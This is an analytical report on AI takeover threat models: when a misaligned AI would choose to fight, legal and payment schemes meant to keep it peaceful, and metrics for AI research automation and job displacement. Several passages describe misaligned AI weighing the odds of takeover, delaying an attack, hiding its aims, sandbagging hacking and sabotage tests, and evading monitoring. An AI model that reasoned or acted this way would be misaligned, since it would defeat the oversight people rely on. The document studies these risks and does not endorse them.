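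The AI in Saklakov's model always wins if it fights, and it gains nothing by waiting, so it attacks at once or never. If an attack could fail and leave the patient AI with nothing, it would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer fighting, even if fighting had no other downside. An AI in less danger of being shut down would need better odds, about 92% if the probability of shutdown were 0.1% per period instead of 1%. But the model also leaves out anything the AI might gain by controlling more resources. If it earned ten times as much after a takeover, a 10% chance of success would be enough for it to prefer fighting at either shutdown probability.

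Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think the law could give AI a reason to stay at peace with people. They believe current law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Companies own AIs, and a company gets less from an AI that shares 40% of its goals than from one that shares 80%, so it will switch off or reprogram a misaligned AI when it can. The AI expects this and resists, which gives people another reason to attack it.

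Threatening the AI with further punishment achieves little, since it already expects people to switch it off. Promising never to do so is also problematic, because the AI has no reason to believe that people will keep the promise as AI improves, and because the promise helps one side only at the other's expense. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might, for example, provide a cure for cancer in return for computing power that it could use for its own aims. A treaty in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But many small trades, repeated indefinitely, could be worth more to both sides than winning a conflict.

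This works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, people may have something to sell for longer than most expect. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either checking a firm's accounts or doing research that earns it $1,000. It gains by paying a person anything less than $1,000 to check the accounts, even if the person takes all week. But if running another copy of the AI costs $1 an hour, the copy can check the accounts, and the person's work is worth only $1. Comparative advantage therefore protects people much better when computing power is scarce than when it is cheap.

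Property rights could also help AIs gather the means for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein consider this danger and still expect the rights to reduce the overall risk, partly because courts can fine an AI that has something to lose. Fines only work if the courts stay strong enough to collect them from a very rich AI.

Some experts worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that lawyers could apply the methods of human rights law, which balance one party's rights against other people's safety and require a fair procedure. In Saklakov's model, such a procedure might make conflict less likely by making shutdown rare. But an AI that knew it was dangerous would still have a reason to fight, because it would expect to lose its case.

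### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Instead of changing the law, AI companies could try to change how AI feels about gambles. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that additional resources quickly become almost worthless to them, and then paying them for their work. In its main example,

value of *w* dollars = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

To this AI, $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.99, and the whole universe is worth no more than 1. If it has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 in total would be enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe, and it might not believe anyone who offered that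 much.

The training wouldn't have to be precise. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $1,000 a day, probably far less than a superintelligent system's work would be worth. An AI that was too risk-averse, however, might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a larger but less certain salary. Forethought considers risk aversion easier to train for than good values, because the AI's other aims could be almost anything. Developers could still try to give the AI good values and rely on risk aversion if that failed.

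Paying a misaligned AI could do more than discourage it from seizing power. The AI might reveal its real aims by how it spent its money, and researchers could then study the AI. It might also do honest research on aligning later AIs, with payment delayed until people could judge the results.

Forethought acknowledges that paying the AIs could give them the means to rebel, but considers this a small danger because AIs will probably be running companies and advising governments anyway. It compares the payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to generals who already command troops. Risk-averse AIs would also avoid risky investments, so their savings would grow slowly. This reasoning is convincing at the minimum payment of 10 cents a day, because ten million copies would together earn only $1 million a day. But Forethought suggests paying up to thousands of times the minimum, partly as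 a safety margin. At a thousand times the minimum, the same copies would earn $1 billion a day. If they pooled their money, they would soon be among the richest actors in the world.

Nobody knows whether an AI trained to be risk-averse would stay that way if it had a chance to seize power. A company could train an AI on bets of less than $1,000 and test it on bets of up to $100,000, but it can't safely offer the AI a real chance to rule the world. In early experiments that Forethought cites, language models learned risk aversion at low stakes, and it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous stakes. An AI that already wanted power might also pretend to be cautious until its training ended.

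A risk-averse AI might want control for the sake of security, because people are unpredictable and could interfere with its aims at any time. Forethought calculates that slightly higher payments would outweigh this motive, provided the AI still thought it was more likely to be paid than to win power. One critic suggested that such an AI might avoid an open attack and instead slowly change what people value without their noticing. If it did, training against sudden takeover would encourage a gradual loss of control.

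The most important objection is that risk aversion may only delay an attempt to seize power until the AI is almost certain to succeed. The AI would keep the deal only while it thought it was more likely to be paid than to win, so an AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would have to be even surer of being paid. Forethought accepts that the method fails for extremely powerful AIs, but hopes that weaker AIs will have helped to solve alignment before such powerful ones exist.

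A critic of the proposal saw some advantage in AIs that take more risks, because they might attempt a takeover early and fail. A failed attempt would be much stronger evidence of danger than an AI confessing in a laboratory for money. A defender replied that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, so people would be taking a risk too. Companies might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. The critic still preferred risk-averse AIs overall, but worried that developers would keep retraining a model until it stopped accepting deals, which might select for AIs that hid their aims better.

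Postponing an attack could still let displacement come first. In the earlier example of an eight-year adoption gap, payments would have to keep the AI peaceful for seven years. By then AI would be doing most of the world's work, so an attack would be more likely to succeed and people would have less to offer in return for peace. The delay would therefore be valuable mainly if people used it to learn how to align the next AIs.

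## Measurements that would show which threshold is closer

It is easier to study which ability arrives first than whether an AI would rather trade with people or seize power from them. Nobody can yet measure that preference, but the competing views on timing imply different patterns in things that companies and governments can count.

If Kokotajlo is right, AI will do most AI research and become very good at hacking while employment and growth still look fairly normal. Erdil and Barnett expect job losses in many occupations before any AI company can do without its researchers. The preemption argument implies that AI able to do most jobs could also hack, plan and persuade about as well as professionals, but it implies nothing about employment because it concerns only what AI can do. On Kulveit's account, people's share of income and their influence over decisions would fall without any AI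 trying to seize power.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect long delays between any new AI ability and its effects, so flat employment fits their view as well as Kokotajlo's. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to test whether AI can already do the jobs that employers still give to people.

### Research inside AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. Some come from experiments, such as comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams. Others come from staff surveys, records of daily work and company accounts.

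One of the easiest to calculate is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff, which gives a capital share of 75%. The share rises to about 82% if AI lets the company cut its staff costs by a third, but also if the company keeps all its staff and its computing costs go up by half. A rising share can therefore come from larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste, as well as from automation.

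If a company's own coding and research agents increase their use of computing power faster than its customers do, AI is probably doing more of the research. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. Competitors would learn a lot from these figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

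A broader version of the capital share, credited to Trammell, also counts human labor in the supply chain. If a company spends 75% of its research budget on computing, and 40 cents of each of those dollars ends up as wages in chip factories, power companies and so on, people receive 55% of the budget and the adjusted capital share is only 45%. This share would approach 100% as AI became self-sufficient, so it bears on whether an AI could survive without people, as well as on how far research has been automated.

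Other measures show what companies trust AI to do. Software could record whether researchers spend their time writing code or reviewing code that AI wrote. A company could also list the actions AI may take without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and survey its staff on how much AI shaped major decisions. These records matter for takeover too, because an AI needs opportunity as well as skill to seize power. The number of researchers is a less useful measure of automation. AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, so the number may stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete.

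Chan and colleagues admit that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. The last steps toward full automation may also be hard to see. If AI did 95% of research work instantly, the remaining human work would limit the speed-up to a factor of 20. At 99%, the limit would be a factor of 100, although the measured level of automation would have risen by only four percentage points.

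### The speed-up of programmers

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turn one measure of this kind into a date. They estimate how many times faster AI makes an AI company's programmers, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a fixed interval. A programmer with useless AI would still work at normal speed, so only the excess over 1 is due to AI. The calculation is

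time left = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1)).

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2 and that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months. He set the final speed-up at 20, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 16 in 20 months and reach the required 19 about a month later, in May 2028.

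| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time left from August 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Anthropic's staff surveys, uncorrected | 8.5 months | May 2027 |
| 3.5 months | The surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 10 months | Twice Kokotajlo's estimate | 42 months | Early 2030 |

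The doubling time matters most because the whole wait is proportional to it. Raising the final speed-up from 20 to 32, the typical figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Lowering the present speed-up from 2 to 1.2 adds about a year. An earlier version of the forecast, which extrapolated the length of the coding tasks AI could complete, was also sensitive to the doubling time. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved a forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they shortened a doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months.

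The shortest doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The excess over 1 (no speed-up) grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. Staff probably exaggerate, but overstating the excess by a constant factor wouldn't change its growth rate. The true doubling time is longer only if their exaggeration has grown, which could happen as enthusiasm for the tools spreads. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

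These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks hardly matters in a forecast of 21 months, but Amodei also wants rules that would block models above certain capability thresholds until safety catches up. Such rules could flatten a trend, and observers might wrongly conclude that the research had become harder.

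Applying the method only to programmers can't show which threshold comes first, since programming is both a step toward automated AI research and an ordinary paid job. Applying it to other occupations too would be more informative. Suppose AI made bookkeepers 1.5 times as fast and the excess over their unaided speed doubled every ten months. They would reach a 20-fold speed-up after more than four years, compared with less than two for the programmers. A widening gap between the two occupations would support Kokotajlo's view, and a closing one would support Erdil and Barnett's.

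### The wider economy

Most economic figures measure what employers have done with AI, so they are better evidence about D-real than about D-cap. Some also respond much faster than others.

AI company revenue moves first, because customers pay as soon as they start using a product, although outsiders may wait months for the figures. Lifland and colleagues use revenue as another way to predict when AI will automate coding. But revenue is a flawed measure of displacement because it mixes quantity with price. If a country's wages total $18 trillion a year, AI revenue of $900 billion could mean that AI does 5% of the country's work at human prices, or half of it at a tenth of the price. The revenue could also come from tools that help people without replacing anyone.

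Employment by occupation shows which jobs are disappearing, but it reacts later than job postings. Employers can stop posting jobs within weeks of deciding to stop hiring, while employment falls only as people leave. Small declines are also hard to interpret, as the dispute over missing American white-collar jobs shows. It might therefore take two or three years to tell a real change from an ordinary slump. The evidence that AI was the cause would be stronger if jobs disappeared in the order in which AI learned to do them, for example if bookkeeping jobs declined before plumbing jobs.

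Labor's share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of companies, land and machines. It is probably the last of these figures to react. Suppose workers receive 60% of a national income of $30 trillion. If AI replaced five million people who each earned $100,000, none of them found other work and total income stayed the same, labor's share would fall by less than two percentage points. If they all found equally well-paid jobs, it wouldn't fall at all. Labor's share is still one of the more important measures of the gradual loss of control, because people who earn little have little influence over what companies produce.

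The share of whole jobs that AI does without people is the most direct measure of D-real and D-cap. Counting the jobs that employers have handed over completely would track progress toward D-real but give no advance warning. To measure D-cap, researchers could choose jobs at random from the whole economy, including physical ones, let AI do each job for several months, and then ask whether the employer would keep the AI at its full cost. A trial of about 400 jobs would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points.

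Epoch AI took a small step in this direction by testing AI on its own staff's work, but the test covered only one employer. A larger trial would be expensive and would need employers willing to risk bad work. But it could reveal D-cap years before employment figures did, because it wouldn't depend on AI already being widely adopted.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which they think dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards. The table draws on the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July and on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September. The wording for OpenAI's self-improvement level and Google DeepMind's research level comes from the two companies' 2025 frameworks, as described by Chan and colleagues.

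| Company and threshold | What triggers it | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical" | With the right tools and access, a model finds unknown flaws and exploits them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra met it |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it |
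| Anthropic, automated AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic decided in November that it had met this |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely | Anthropic assesses this in its risk reports |
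| Google DeepMind, machine learning research | A model could significantly accelerate AI development | DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration with Gemini 4 Argon |

The doubling in Anthropic's research threshold refers to progress, not staff productivity. Suppose that in a normal year the company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress has doubled when one year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 81-fold. The other trigger is looser than wage parity, because AI could meet it while costing several times as much as the researchers.

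Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed, which explains why two statements from November seem to conflict. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The safety document for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, dated a day earlier, states that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

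None of these thresholds is the same as takeover capability. A model can be "Critical" at hacking without money, allies or any way to keep its chips running. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closer, because it depends on the access and trust people have given the AI as well as its skills. But it requires only that serious sabotage be plausible, so AI should normally reach it well before T-cap.

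Companies can also change the thresholds. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting its safety framework. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy measured a doubling against progress from 2018 to 2024, while the July version measures it against the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anyone comparing models from different years has to apply the same definition to all of them.

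### What different patterns would mean

The next table combines the measures. The judgments about strength are rough.

| Pattern | What it supports | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Research and cyber measures rise, employment is flat, and AI fails trials of whole jobs | Takeover capability comes first | Moderately, because the missing job skills might arrive soon and a takeover may need more than research and hacking |
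| The same, but AI passes trials of whole jobs | A long adoption gap, in which a takeover could come before displacement | Strongly for the gap, weakly for which ability came first |
| Research, cyber and employment measures all change together | The skills arrive at about the same time, or job skills came earlier | Weakly, until somebody knows how late employment reacts |
| Employment falls in many occupations while AI research still depends on people | Broad automation comes first | Strongly, if AI has demonstrably taken over the work |

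If employment and the research measures begin to change at the same time, AI may still have learned to do the jobs first, because employment may take longer to react. Suppose employment reacts three years after AI learns to do the jobs, while the research measures react within six months of AI learning to do the research. If both begin to change at the start of 2030, AI learned to do the jobs by early 2027 and the research no earlier than mid-2029.

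Flat employment is weak evidence because employers could be slow to adopt AI on either view. Suppose someone gives the first and last views in the table equal odds. They think rising research and cyber measures with flat employment are 80% likely if takeover capability comes first and 50% likely if broad automation does. Seeing this pattern should raise their confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 62%. If they instead saw employment move first, which they consider 5% likely on the first view and 30% likely on the last, their confidence in the first view should fall from 50% to about 14%. The trials of whole jobs would be valuable because they could distinguish between the first two rows without waiting for employers to adopt AI.

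### What the measurements miss

AI companies can use a model for their own research before they release it, so tests of public models may be out of date. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Even with this rule, a model could help build its successor two weeks after it was ready. Research measures would have to cover unreleased models and be nearly continuous to give outsiders much warning.

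Companies also control most of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, and one looking for investors is tempted to overstate it. They suggest that outside organizations collect some of the data themselves, using the same procedure at every company.

High test scores can overstate how useful a model is at work, because the answers may have been in its training data, or because the test has a clear goal and real research doesn't. Scores can also understate how dangerous a model is, because it may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. A misaligned AI planning a takeover, for example, would have a reason to do badly on tests of hacking or sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility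 that models notice tests more often than the company believes, and that they have stronger hidden abilities.

Researchers can safely test only parts of an AI's takeover capability, because a realistic test of the whole would give the AI a chance to succeed. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of a company's systems and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. If the monitoring detects one in five harmful steps and the AI needs ten steps, it has about an 89% chance of catching the AI at least once, assuming each step gives an independent chance of detection. If the AI uses the same method throughout and the monitoring can't detect that method, it may miss every step.

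Such an experiment shows whether an AI could get away with sabotage when told to try, but not whether it would try unprompted. Companies can count the attempts they discover in real work, but a falling count might mean either that AI attempts sabotage less often or that it hides its attempts better. Adding up results for hacking, persuasion and sabotage wouldn't show whether AI could seize power, since a takeover would require it to combine these skills against governments that fight back. A large enough trial could measure D-cap fairly directly, but any date for T-cap will depend on judgments about which skills a takeover needs and how well people would resist.
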